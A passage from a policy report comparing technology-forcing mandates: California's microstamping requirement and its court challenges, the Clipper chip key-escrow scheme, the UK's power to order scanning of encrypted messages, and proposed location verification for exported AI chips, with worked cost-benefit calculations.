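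Pistols already on the roster could stay there without microstamping. In *Boland v. Bonta* (2023), a federal district court found that the state had added no new semiautomatic models to the roster since May 2013. A witness testified that no commercial manufacturer anywhere had produced a pistol with the technology. The plaintiffs in a second case, *Renna v. Bonta* (2023), put the number of approved handguns at nearly 1,300 in 2013 and 815 in October 2022. Models also leave the roster when a company changes the design or stops paying the annual fee, so microstamping did not cause all of that decline. But it kept new semiautomatic models from replacing the ones that left.

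In 2020 the legislature reduced the requirement to one mark per cartridge case. It also ordered the state to remove three older pistols from the roster for each new one it added, which would have reduced the choice of pistols further if any manufacturer had met the microstamping requirement.

### What the tests found

In the best-known experiment, the graduate student Michael Beddow and his colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested nine kinds of gun. They fitted engraved firing pins to .40-caliber Smith & Wesson pistols that highway patrol cadets used in training. After about 2,500 shots, the letters and numbers on the tips of the pins were worn but still legible. Bar codes and dot patterns around the edges had worn badly.

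Results varied with the gun and the ammunition. In a .22-caliber pistol, the firing pin struck the brass of the cartridge instead of the softer primer, according to UC Davis' *Firearms Microstamping Feasible but Variable, Study Finds*. The 2007 law also required a second mark, made by another part of the gun. The study did not test one, but the researchers doubted how well it would work because it might also have to be stamped into brass.

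UC Davis' *Study on Microstamping of Guns* estimates that engraving pins for every handgun sold in California would cost about $8 per pin in the first year and under $2 later. The researchers wanted a larger test of about 3,000 pins, because nine guns could not represent the hundreds of brands on sale. At $8 each, the pins would have cost $24,000, though guns, ammunition and examiners would have added much more.

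Both sides can cite this study. Beddow testified in the *Boland* case that the study found microstamping "not suitable for mass implementation," because engineers would have to adapt it to each model of pistol. The university called the technology feasible. Both conclusions can be true because a code can work well in one pistol while its performance in another is unknown.

Later state studies were more favorable. New Jersey reported positive results in February 2024. *California Finds Microstamping Viable*, from the pro-microstamping site The Smoking Gun, reports that California state examiners checked ten cartridge cases from each pistol they tested and found identifiable marks. It adds that studies since 2006 found legible codes on most cases.

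Ten cases are too few to measure reliability. A pistol that fails to leave a legible code on one shot in four would still mark all ten about 6 percent of the time. But microstamping may not need to be very reliable to help the police. If 60 percent of marks are legible and a shooter leaves three cases behind, the chance that at least one is legible is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. This assumes that each mark succeeds or fails independently, but a worn pin or unsuitable ammunition could spoil all three.

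In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reviewed the research for Congress without doing experiments of its own. It found "significant disagreement regarding the viability of this technology," as quoted by CAT Outdoors, a gun website critical of the mandate. NIST found no large, independent blind study, in which examiners would read marks without knowing the right answers. Existing studies used few observers and stamps from a single manufacturer, so nobody can reliably estimate the error rate in real investigations. The Davis researchers asked for a larger test nearly two decades ago, but how often the marks are legible across ordinary guns is still unknown.

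### The 2018 ruling on impossibility

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, sued California after the 2013 certification. It relied on an 1872 provision of the state's Civil Code that reads, "The law never requires impossibilities." The association argued that courts should not enforce the requirement because no company could make a pistol that left two marks.

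The state's lawyers called microstamping an "emerging" technology and said lawmakers often pass laws to force industries to innovate, according to the Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court throws out lawsuit challenging unusual bullet identification law*. Thirteen environmental law professors supported the state with an amicus brief defending the legislature's authority to pass technology-forcing laws, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing* (2017).

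In June 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled for the state. The case had not reached the evidence stage, so the judges assumed that compliance was impossible. They held that, even so, the 1872 provision helps courts interpret a law but does not let them strike one down. A court may excuse someone from an impossible duty if the legislature would have wanted that, as past courts had done with filing deadlines. The judges found no sign that the legislature wanted such an exception for microstamping.

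Justice Ming Chin agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far in ruling out exceptions. He pointed out that the certification covered only patents, so it could not have settled whether anyone could comply with the law. He would have left courts free to excuse a particular company that could not comply.

Under the ruling, an industry in California cannot defeat a technology-forcing law just by showing that nobody can meet it yet. The court did not decide whether microstamping works, whether the department's certification was sound, whether the law was constitutional or whether passing such a law is wise. It also did not require the legislature to justify its forecast, as the EPA had to justify its own.

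The law barred companies from selling new pistol models without microstamping but did not require them to make pistols with it. They could therefore comply even if microstamping was impossible, and they did so by selling no new models. A law that bars exports of AI chips lacking a certain safeguard would work the same way.

### The constitutional challenge

Gun owners had also sued in federal court under the Second Amendment. In August 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the requirement in *Pena v. Lindley* as a reasonable way to help solve crimes. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, calling the state's test so "demanding that no gun manufacturer can meet it," as Courthouse News reported. He thought a laboratory could settle whether the test was feasible.

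In 2022 the US Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws. A state must now show that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, and serving public safety is no longer enough. In March 2023 Judge Cormac Carney applied the new test in *Boland* and blocked the microstamping requirement. He also blocked two older requirements, for an indicator that shows when a pistol is loaded and a mechanism that stops it from firing without its magazine. A second federal judge reached the same conclusion two weeks later in *Renna*.

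Feasibility still mattered under the new test. California compared microstamping to the serial numbers that gunmakers have long used. Carney rejected the comparison because any company can add a serial number, while requiring a feature that no company supplies keeps every new model off the market and burdens buyers much more. He also doubted the state's safety argument for the two older features, because 800 of the 832 handguns then on the roster lacked them.

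California appealed. The Ninth Circuit let the state enforce the two older requirements while the appeal was pending but left the block on microstamping in place. As of September 2026, a panel of 11 judges had not decided the appeal.

### The replacement law

In September 2023 California removed microstamping from its definition of an unsafe handgun and created a new microstamping requirement through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 452* (2023). The new law requires one mark, which must be legible with "reasonable reliability" after repeated firing. Gunmakers can also no longer block the technology by refusing to supply it, because other companies can get a license to make engraved firing pins, the state can pay them to do so, and a dealer or gunsmith can install the pins.

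The law proceeds in stages:

| Step | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate whether the technology is viable | March 1, 2025 | State reported on July 18, 2025, that it is |
| Publish performance standards | September 1, 2025 | Standards are in the state's regulations |
| Start taking license applications | January 1, 2026 | State has published a testing and application procedure |
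| Fund at least one licensed producer | July 1, 2026 | No award announced by early August |
| Decide whether parts or pistols are available | July 1, 2027 | Still to come |
| Dealers must sell only microstamping pistols | January 1, 2028 | Depends on the previous step |

The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* explains that the final requirement takes effect only if the department finds that the technology is viable and that parts or finished pistols are available. The replacement law therefore has the feasibility check that the 2007 law lacked. Pistols made or delivered to a dealer before 2028 are exempt, and altering a pistol to stop it from leaving a mark is a crime.

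The funding step may matter more than the finding of viability, because without a producer the state would struggle to determine in 2027 that parts are available. The department announced no grant or contract by the July 2026 deadline, though it may have made one without publicizing it. *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes* (Edwards, 2026) notes that the law sets no penalty for the department if it fails to fund a producer. The cost is also uncertain. According to CAT Outdoors, one of the technology's inventors estimates $3 to $10 per gun, while industry representatives predict price increases of more than $200.

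New pistols are reaching California again. On September 3, 2026, the state added 25 semiautomatic models to the roster, 20 of them from Smith & Wesson, according to the California Rifle & Pistol Association's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026). The association, a plaintiff in *Boland*, says the roster would freeze again without the court's order. Microstamping is unlikely to cause another freeze, because the 2023 law removed it from the roster's requirements.

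### A refusal to try or an indirect ban

Supporters of the law can point out that the industry never made a serious attempt. Beddow told the court that he knew of no effort by manufacturers to adopt microstamping, although his group had estimated the cost at a few dollars a pin. Companies also had little to lose by holding out together, because they could keep selling their older models, whereas carmakers could not keep selling 1974 cars in 1975. A gunmaker that succeeded would have undermined the others' claim that compliance was impossible and encouraged other states to copy the law.

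Critics see the law as an indirect ban on new pistols. The legislature required a second mark that the Davis researchers had not tested. The state put the requirement into force after checking only the patents, then kept it for years while no new models arrived. The rule removing three old pistols from the roster for each new one added looks more like an attempt to reduce the supply of guns than to improve them. The law also exempted police officers, many of whom carry pistols that are not on the roster.

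The 25 models added in September 2026 still had to meet the two older safety requirements, so companies had evidently been willing to design pistols with those features for California. This makes it unlikely that they were boycotting the state's rules in general. Microstamping was either much harder to build than those features or much less welcome to the companies and their customers. No manufacturer has published the results of a real attempt, so nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

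The critics have the better case about the 2007 version, because its requirement for two marks had little evidence behind it and in effect banned new models for a decade. The supporters are more convincing about a single mark, which worked in several pistols and which the industry could have tested widely at modest cost. When companies say something is impossible but have not tried it, their claim deserves little weight, as Nvidia's rapid progress on location checks suggests. But their refusal to try does not prove that the technology works. California could have paid for the test of 3,000 pins before it made the requirement binding.

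### The five questions

1. **Did a prototype exist?** Yes, for a code on the firing pin, which worked in some guns. The Davis study did not test the second mark that the 2007 law required.
2. **Could the regulator measure success?** Yes, by firing pistols and counting legible marks, but nobody did so on a large scale. Whether the marks would help solve crimes was harder to measure because no such pistols were on sale.
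3. **Did those who had to comply gain from failure?** Gunmakers lost sales of new models but could keep selling old ones, and they avoided a feature that many of their customers opposed. The technology's inventors stood to gain from success but did not make pistols.
4. **Who would try to defeat the mechanism?** Some criminals would, though probably not all. The industry and gun-rights groups fought the law openly, in court and through the patent system.
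5. **What happened when the deadline was missed?** The state kept the requirement in force, and new semiautomatic models stayed off the market until a court intervened. California then replaced it with a law that takes effect only if the technology is available.

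## The Clipper chip and the UK power to scan encrypted messages

In 1993 the US government asked manufacturers to put an encryption chip called Clipper into telephones. It planned to keep a copy of every chip's key so that police with a court order could listen to calls. The chip sold poorly, and the government gave up the policy by the end of the decade. In 2023 the UK Parliament passed section 121 of the Online Safety Act, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order online services to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. By mid-November 2026 Ofcom had not announced approval of any tool. In both cases, the people the government most wanted to catch had good reason to get around the mechanism, as smugglers of AI chips do.

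### The case for key escrow

Police who tap an encrypted phone call hear only noise. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), a presidential directive released with a press statement, warned that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals could hide behind encryption. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote a 1992 FBI report that predicted an "electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities." Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip.

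Officials saw three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress ordered. They could do nothing and lose many wiretaps, promote weak encryption that left honest users exposed, or promote strong encryption and keep a copy of the keys. They chose the third, called key escrow because an escrow agent holds something valuable for others under agreed rules.

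Clipper would have made most people's calls more private. Few callers used encryption, and an eavesdropper could tap a line with a pair of clips in the basement of an apartment building. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for the existing government standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the 24 extra bits made guessing the key about 17 million times harder.

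### How police would have read a call

The system worked in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own. Two federal agencies each received one part of that key.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra block of data. It contained the serial number and the temporary key for that call, locked with the chip's permanent key.
3. Police who had recorded the call used another key, common to all Clipper chips, to read the serial number.
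4. They took the serial number and their court authorization to the two agencies, which released their parts of the permanent key.
5. Police combined the parts, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

A corrupt official with only one agency's part of the permanent key would learn nothing about the key. For example, if the key is 1011 and the first agency holds a random number, 0110, then the second agency holds 1101. Police recover the key by writing a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match.

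The protection was weaker if both agencies could be corrupt at the same time. One was NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the other was a division of the Treasury, so both answered to the president. The Treasury could also conduct some wiretaps itself, which gave it a possible conflict of interest.

### Voluntary, with pressure

In February 1994 the Commerce Department adopted key escrow as a voluntary federal standard. The White House denied any intention of "mandating the use of a particular technology" in its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994). The government relied on its purchasing and its export rules instead.

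AT&T announced a phone encryption device in 1992 that gave the government no copy of the keys. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T then recalled the original version. The Justice Department planned to buy several thousand Clipper devices using a fund of seized criminal assets.

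American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to sell it abroad. The 1994 policy let them export Clipper products to most countries. The export rules also affected the domestic market, because manufacturers often made a single version of a product for both markets, weak enough to export.

These inducements did not create much demand. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 phone encryption devices, according to the National Research Council. That total covers four models, only two of which contained Clipper. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were government customers, and no other company made a full product around the chip. Key escrow spread further where the government was the customer. The National Security Agency (NSA) sought 750,000 computer cards with the same escrow system for a Defense Department messaging network.

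### The flaw Matt Blaze found

The White House promised that outside experts would examine Skipjack, but it announced the chip before they had done so. Several experts with security clearances reviewed the cipher in 1993 and found no significant shortcut to breaking it, though they had limited time and resources. They did not review the mechanism that was supposed to give the police access.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tested the Clipper chip's mechanism for police access. The NSA gave him samples of a related device and agreed that he could publish his findings. In April 1994, two months after the government adopted the standard, he wrote a paper describing a flaw. A user could keep the strong encryption and communicate with unmodified devices while sending access data that looked valid but was useless to the police.

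NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations and that Blaze's method was too slow for live phone calls. Government researchers had already accepted that a user who was willing to "invest substantial time and trouble" could defeat the access feature. NIST added that anyone avoiding the police would probably use a device without escrow or add a second layer of encryption.

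This was a fair answer to Blaze, but it was also a concession that criminals who planned ahead could avoid key escrow altogether. Officials replied that many criminals are careless and use whatever is available. That is plausible, but their carelessness would have helped investigators only if Clipper became the ordinary choice, which was unlikely for a voluntary device at that price.

### Foreign buyers and the end of the policy

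American technology companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products whose keys the US government held, and those customers had alternatives. In 1993 an industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market, compared with 133 American ones. Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, had also spread around the world, although most people found it too hard to use.

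In 1996 the National Research Council recommended that the government try key escrow in its own work and stop promoting it aggressively to others. It argued that nobody had experience running escrow on a large scale, that people with something to hide could easily avoid it, that imposing one solution could hold back a fast-changing industry, and that nobody knew whether customers would accept it.

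The administration had already begun to change the plan in July 1996, when it proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys and began calling the system "key recovery." In October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building products with key recovery. They would have to show progress every six months to keep their licenses.

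Gore's offer was closer to technology forcing than Clipper had been, because it used access to foreign markets to make companies develop something new. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to work on key recovery, but it is unclear how many meant to deliver it, since a company can show progress for quite a while on a product it hopes never to sell. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company was a founding member, attacked the idea in the *New York Times* less than a year later.

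In 1997 a policy paper from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. The US government dropped its key escrow policy around the end of that year, and by the end of the decade companies no longer needed a special license to export mass-market products with strong encryption.

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign sales did most to end the policy. None of the 11 named Blaze's finding as the decisive cause, and the policy outlasted his paper by about three years. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, partly because it required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and several interviewees had reputations to protect, but they came from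 both sides and most agreed about industry's influence.

Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim about foreign sales. He suggested that the keys to products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed in Turkey, subject to Turkish court orders. This might have reassured some governments, but many countries would have had to build and protect their own stores of keys.

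The feared loss of wiretaps to encryption was slow to happen. Blaze cites federal figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and it never kept them from the evidence. The figures exclude wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption to block them. They also predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt everything by default, so they are better evidence about the 1990s than about today.

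### What section 121 allows

Many messaging apps now use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. The company running the app cannot check the pictures people send, and abusers use such services to exchange images of child abuse. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* reports that AI has made this material more common. The British government argues that companies should not escape a duty to look for abuse by designing a service that hides it.

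Section 121 lets Ofcom issue a "technology notice" when it considers one necessary and proportionate. Ofcom describes two kinds of order it could make about child abuse material:

- **Use an accredited tool.** Ofcom or a body it appoints must first have found that the tool meets minimum standards of accuracy.
- **Use "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool.** The company must try to produce or obtain technology that meets those standards.

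An order to use an accredited tool is limited by what is feasible, since the tool must already exist. An order to develop one would be technology-forcing, but a company that made a genuine effort and failed would still have complied.

### Scanning before encryption

The main proposal for encrypted services is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks an image before the app encrypts it. In a simple version, the software turns the image into a short code, compares it with the codes of known abuse images, and reports any match.

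Supporters argue that scanning messages on the phone before they are sent is the only way to find abuse material on end-to-end encrypted services. They can also say that it leaves the encryption itself alone, because nobody can read the message in transit. Opponents answer that scanning breaks the service's promise that nobody else learns what a message contains. A government could also add other kinds of images to the list the scanner checks for, and attackers would have new software to exploit.

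Both descriptions of the technology are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether security means protecting a message in transit or keeping its contents private from start to finish. Better engineering could reduce errors and make the software harder to attack, but it could not let a company detect certain messages while guaranteeing that nobody checks them.

Even rare errors matter because nearly all the images on a large service are innocent. Suppose people send a billion images a day, of which 1,000 show abuse. A tool that finds 90 percent of those and flags one innocent image in a million would report 900 abusive images and about 1,000 innocent ones, so more than half of its reports would be wrong.

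Apple announced a client-side scanning system in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after heavy criticism. While Parliament was debating the Online Safety Act, the messaging service Signal said it would leave the UK rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would refuse to comply.

On September 6, 2023, Lord Parkinson, the minister handling the bill in the House of Lords, said that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met the accuracy standards. Some opponents welcomed this as a retreat, but the government said its policy had not changed, and the statement did not alter the bill.

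The minister's phrase "technically feasible" was ambiguous. It could mean that a tool recognizes abuse accurately, or that it does so without making the service less secure. The accreditation standards cover accuracy, and Ofcom would presumably have to consider security when deciding whether a notice was proportionate. California's microstamping law had a similar gap, because nobody had to certify that the technology worked.

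### Accreditation up to late 2026

Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* explains that Ofcom needs an accreditation scheme before it can use this power. Preparing the scheme has taken most of the time since the Act became law in October 2023.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Ofcom consulted on accuracy standards and draft guidance | December 2024 to March 2025 |
| Ofcom advised the government and published its guidance on notices | May 8, 2026 |
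| Government published the minimum standards | September 4, 2026 |
| Ofcom accredits a tool | None announced by mid-November 2026 |

Ofcom chose an audit-based system over mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Audits are cheaper and may suit tools that handle images few people can legally possess. But an auditor who relies on a developer's own tests is less likely to find the kind of flaw Blaze found by experimenting with the device himself.

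On November 16, 2026, Ofcom announced new rules for online platforms but left out client-side scanning because it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices" (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Large platforms will have to search only publicly shared material for abuse images, including ones nobody has identified before. For encrypted group chats, a platform may judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that appear in a British police report. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027.

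Ofcom left the question of client-side scanning to section 121. It may therefore be able to order a messaging company to put a scanner in its own app but unable to order Apple to scan everything on an iPhone. Ofcom has not tried to order a company to add a scanner, and a company that received such an order would very likely challenge it in court.

### Promoting a design or holding a power in reserve

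The American government committed to one secret design before inviting outsiders to examine it. When Blaze found the flaw, the story ran on the front page of the *New York Times*. The National Research Council thought the secretive process had damaged key escrow's reputation so badly that people could no longer discuss its merits calmly. But Blaze at least had a device to test, and he found its flaw before many people relied on it. The program was also voluntary, so the government could abandon it without stranding an industry that had spent years complying.

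By delaying, the UK has avoided putting an untested scanner on millions of phones and has given researchers time to look for weaknesses before anyone has to install one. But three years after the Act passed, the two sides are no closer to agreeing whether scanning can be secure. Parliament left the decision to a regulator, which so far has mostly dealt with the easier question of accuracy.

A power that applies only when scanning technology is feasible also gives a company that opposes scanning a reason not to develop the technology, because success would make an order more likely. Ofcom could respond by ordering the company to use its best endeavours to develop it, but would then have to judge whether the company was really trying, as the EPA had to judge carmakers' good faith in 1972. Companies that sell detection tools have a reason to develop them, but they cannot build them into another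 company's encrypted app without that company's help.

Foreign customers may matter in the UK case too, because a global messaging company would have to choose between running a separate British version and leaving the UK. Critics have raised the same worry about access by a foreign government when complaining that tracking AI chips would create back doors, although a location check reveals far less than a copy of an encryption key.

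### The five questions

1. **Did a prototype exist?** Clipper was a finished chip, but outsiders had not tested its access mechanism. For section 121, Ofcom has high confidence in existing tools for detecting abuse images. No tool has won general acceptance as safe for end-to-end encrypted services.
2. **Could the regulator measure success?** The US government could count Clipper devices, but not the criminals who chose other encryption. Ofcom can measure a tool's accuracy on sample images. It would struggle to measure any loss of security or the amount of abuse that moved to other services.
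3. **Did those who had to comply gain from failure?** Nobody had to buy Clipper, but technology companies gained when the policy ended and they could export strong encryption. Messaging companies that promise privacy gain if no scanning tool qualifies. Makers of detection tools gain if one does.
4. **Who would try to defeat the mechanism?** Careful criminals would have avoided Clipper, and foreign governments had no reason to buy it. Abusers could alter their images or switch to an app that ignores British law. Many law-abiding people also object to both mechanisms and might choose other products.
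5. **What happened when the deadline was missed?** Neither policy set a date by which companies had to have working technology. The US government revised its plan several times and then relaxed the export rules. The UK government has kept its power in reserve while Ofcom builds the accreditation scheme.

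## When a mandate for unready technology is justified

Two of the six earlier mandates, the 1970 exhaust limits and the rule on locating emergency callers, produced roughly what the government asked for, though late. The other four did not, although electric cars eventually reached California's target with a lot of help from elsewhere.

### The cases compared

The table applies the five questions to each case. The Clipper chip and the British scanning power count as one case but have separate rows.

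| Case | Did a prototype exist? | Could the regulator measure success? | Who gained from failure? | Who would try to defeat it? | What happened at the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Yes, but not a durable one | Yes in the laboratory, less well on the road | Carmakers | Some manufacturers and drivers | Interim limits, with the full ones 5 to 18 years late |
| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | Yes, with poor batteries | Yes, by counting sales | Carmakers and oil companies | Almost nobody in secret | State dropped early targets and later set higher ones |
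| Emergency calls, 1996 | Yes, in trials | Yes, though averages hid bad areas | Carriers, slightly | Almost nobody | New schedules for each company |
| Cellulosic fuel, 2007 | Yes, in pilot plants | Yes, by counting credits | Refiners, in part | Some sellers of fake credits | Yearly cuts and a substitute fuel |
| Microstamping, 2007 | Yes for one mark, not for two | Yes, but nobody did so on a large scale | Gunmakers, in part | Some criminals | No new models until a court intervened |
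| Clipper chip, 1993 | Yes, with an undiscovered flaw | No | Technology companies | Careful criminals | No deadline, and the government gave up |
| UK scanning power, 2023 | Yes for detection, not for secure use in encrypted apps | Accuracy yes, security no | Messaging companies | Abusers | No deadline, and no approved tool yet |

A mandate should be more likely to succeed when a prototype exists, officials can measure the result in everyday use, and users have no reason to defeat the mechanism. The success of the exhaust and emergency-call rules fits that pattern fairly well, as do the failures of microstamping and Clipper. The electric car and cellulosic fuel mandates do not fit, because they did poorly even though both technologies had prototypes, officials could count both, and hardly anyone wanted to sabotage them.

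All of these technologies had a prototype of some kind, so the cases are easier to tell apart by what the prototype still lacked. The catalytic converter had to last longer and phone location had to work across whole networks, and engineers could make progress on both problems. Electric cars and cellulosic fuel had to become much cheaper, and in the meantime drivers could keep buying gasoline cars and gasoline.

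Legal substitutes undermined other mandates too. Gun buyers could choose an older pistol, and callers could choose encryption without a government key, but nobody could buy a new car exempt from the exhaust limits. The availability of a substitute fits the outcomes better than any of the five questions does, but this explanation deserves some suspicion because it is easy to find one that fits six cases once the results are known.

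The cases are least helpful on how mandates hold up against adversaries, because none of the six tested a widely used, required mechanism against a determined adversary. Clipper ended more because of fear of losing foreign sales than because of anything criminals did, and no microstamping pistol reached a criminal who might have filed off the code. Volkswagen comes closest to such a test, and its software fooled regulators for about seven years.

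These six hand-picked cases also cannot show how often such mandates succeed. They are famous, well-documented disputes, and mandates that worked or lapsed without attracting much attention would be harder to find. Even in a random sample, two successes in six would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Location verification

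Location verification resembles the successful mandates in most respects. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already runs on more than 100,000 chips and checks their locations using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would require few technical changes. Nvidia also privately assured Representative Bill Foster that chip tracking is feasible, but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

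Foreign buyers also have few substitutes while American designers lead the market. The main substitutes are older chips already abroad, which cannot produce the signed reports.

Skilled attackers have not yet publicly tested the prototype. This gap is more like the converter's durability problem than the battery's cost problem, because a government can hire people to do the testing and get results before a rule takes effect. Measurement is only partly solved, because officials could count chips that stop responding but couldn't tell a chip with a copied key from any other.

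Nvidia already requires many foreign customers to use the software, so a law would add less than it would have in 2025. It would still make the requirement permanent and extend it to other chip designers. Nvidia's power over its customers comes partly from the scarcity of chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that neoclouds must name their own customers before Nvidia allocates them any chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if a data center runs late. Customers accept these conditions while demand exceeds supply, but they may refuse once they can buy elsewhere, and Nvidia could then drop the conditions.

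*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that defers more invasive mechanisms, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. Deferring them fits the evidence, but a mandate for location checks is justified now if the government also pays outsiders to try to defeat the checks and investigates chips that stop responding.

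### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters reasonably reply that a safeguard need not stop every adversary. A location check that made large-scale smuggling unprofitable could be worth having even if a foreign intelligence service could defeat it. The policy institute IAPS says such checks are meant to deter and catch smugglers.

There seems to be a lot of smuggling to deter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one, and the figures can't be compared directly with chip counts. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

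Trade records also support this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs data can disagree for innocent reasons, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by differences in paperwork.

The reply depends on how the cost of beating the check grows with the number of chips smuggled. Suppose a smuggler makes $10,000 on each chip. If extracting a key takes $20,000 of laboratory work per chip, smuggling loses money at any scale. Now suppose someone can spend $5 million to find a software flaw that works on every chip. That comes to $50,000 per chip for a dealer who moves 100 chips, who would give up, but only $500 per chip for a ring that moves 10,000, which would carry on. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a check with a reusable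 flaw would stop small smugglers and not large ones, the opposite of what supporters promise.

For a mandate to be justified, smugglers must also have no easier way to get computing power. Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, where the chips would pass a location check because they are in permitted locations. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, and Faisal reports that foreign data centers now need a license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that export rules already use to grade chips, the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The rule makes location checks more useful by restricting this alternative to smuggling.

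People who accept the reply can still disagree about its value, depending on what they fear. Halving the median estimate would leave about 330,000 H100-equivalents. That would slow a country limited by its total computing power. It would do much less to stop a well-supported developer from training one dangerous model, because that developer would probably get the remaining chips first.

### When officials rely on the check

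The reply fails most clearly if officials relax export rules because a location check exists. Suppose a region imports 1 million chips a year and smugglers divert 10 percent of them, or 100,000. The check halves that rate to 5 percent, and officials respond by allowing imports to grow to 2.5 million. Smugglers then divert 125,000 chips a year, more than before the check.

If the check prevents a share *r* of diversion, exports can grow by this factor before the gain disappears:

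Break-even growth = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If a check prevents half of diversion, exports can double without increasing total diversion, and if it prevents 80 percent, they can grow fivefold. The danger comes from misjudging *r*. If officials believe a check prevents 80 percent of diversion and it really prevents 20 percent, export growth of 25 percent cancels the whole benefit, while officials think exports can grow much more. Larger exports also bring in money and strengthen ties with friendly countries, so a government might accept some extra diversion, but it should do so knowingly.

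Governments do relax these rules for reasons unrelated to safeguards. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent fee. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that officials then stopped presuming they would deny such exports and began reviewing them case by case. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there, but the sales could have had a large effect. The think tank IFP estimated that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

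That estimate covers legal sales to China, not sales to third countries that rely on a location check, but it shows that one licensing decision can outweigh a great deal of smuggling. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for some advanced chips. This power would be useful if members asked for the results of attempts to defeat the location check before letting a sale proceed.

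### A worked comparison with funding research

The alternative to a mandate is seldom to do nothing. A government could fund the research and require nothing, so the mandate has to beat that option. It does so when:

(Pm − Pf) × B > C + (1 − Pm) × F

- **Pm** is the chance of getting a working mechanism with a mandate.
- **Pf** is the chance of getting one with research funding alone.
- **B** is the benefit of a working mechanism.
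- **C** is the extra cost of the mandate.
- **F** is the harm of false assurance if the mandate produces something that doesn't work.

In this example, which uses invented numbers in arbitrary units, Pm is 0.6, Pf is 0.35, B is 100, C is 10 and F is 30. The mandate adds (0.6 − 0.35) × 100 = 25 in expected benefit and 10 + (1 − 0.6) × 30 = 22 in expected cost and harm. The balance is +3, so the mandate is narrowly justified. If adversaries can defeat the mechanism often enough to halve its benefit, the expected benefit falls to 12.5 and the balance to −9.5.

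The table makes each number a tenth less favorable to the mandate, one at a time.

| Number | Original value | Less favorable value | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pm | 0.6 | 0.54 | −4.8 |
| Pf | 0.35 | 0.385 | −0.5 |
| B | 100 | 90 | +0.5 |
| F | 30 | 33 | +1.8 |
| C | 10 | 11 | +2.0 |

The chance that the mandate works matters most, because a lower chance both reduces the expected benefit and makes false assurance more likely. Compliance cost, which companies tend to talk about most, matters least.

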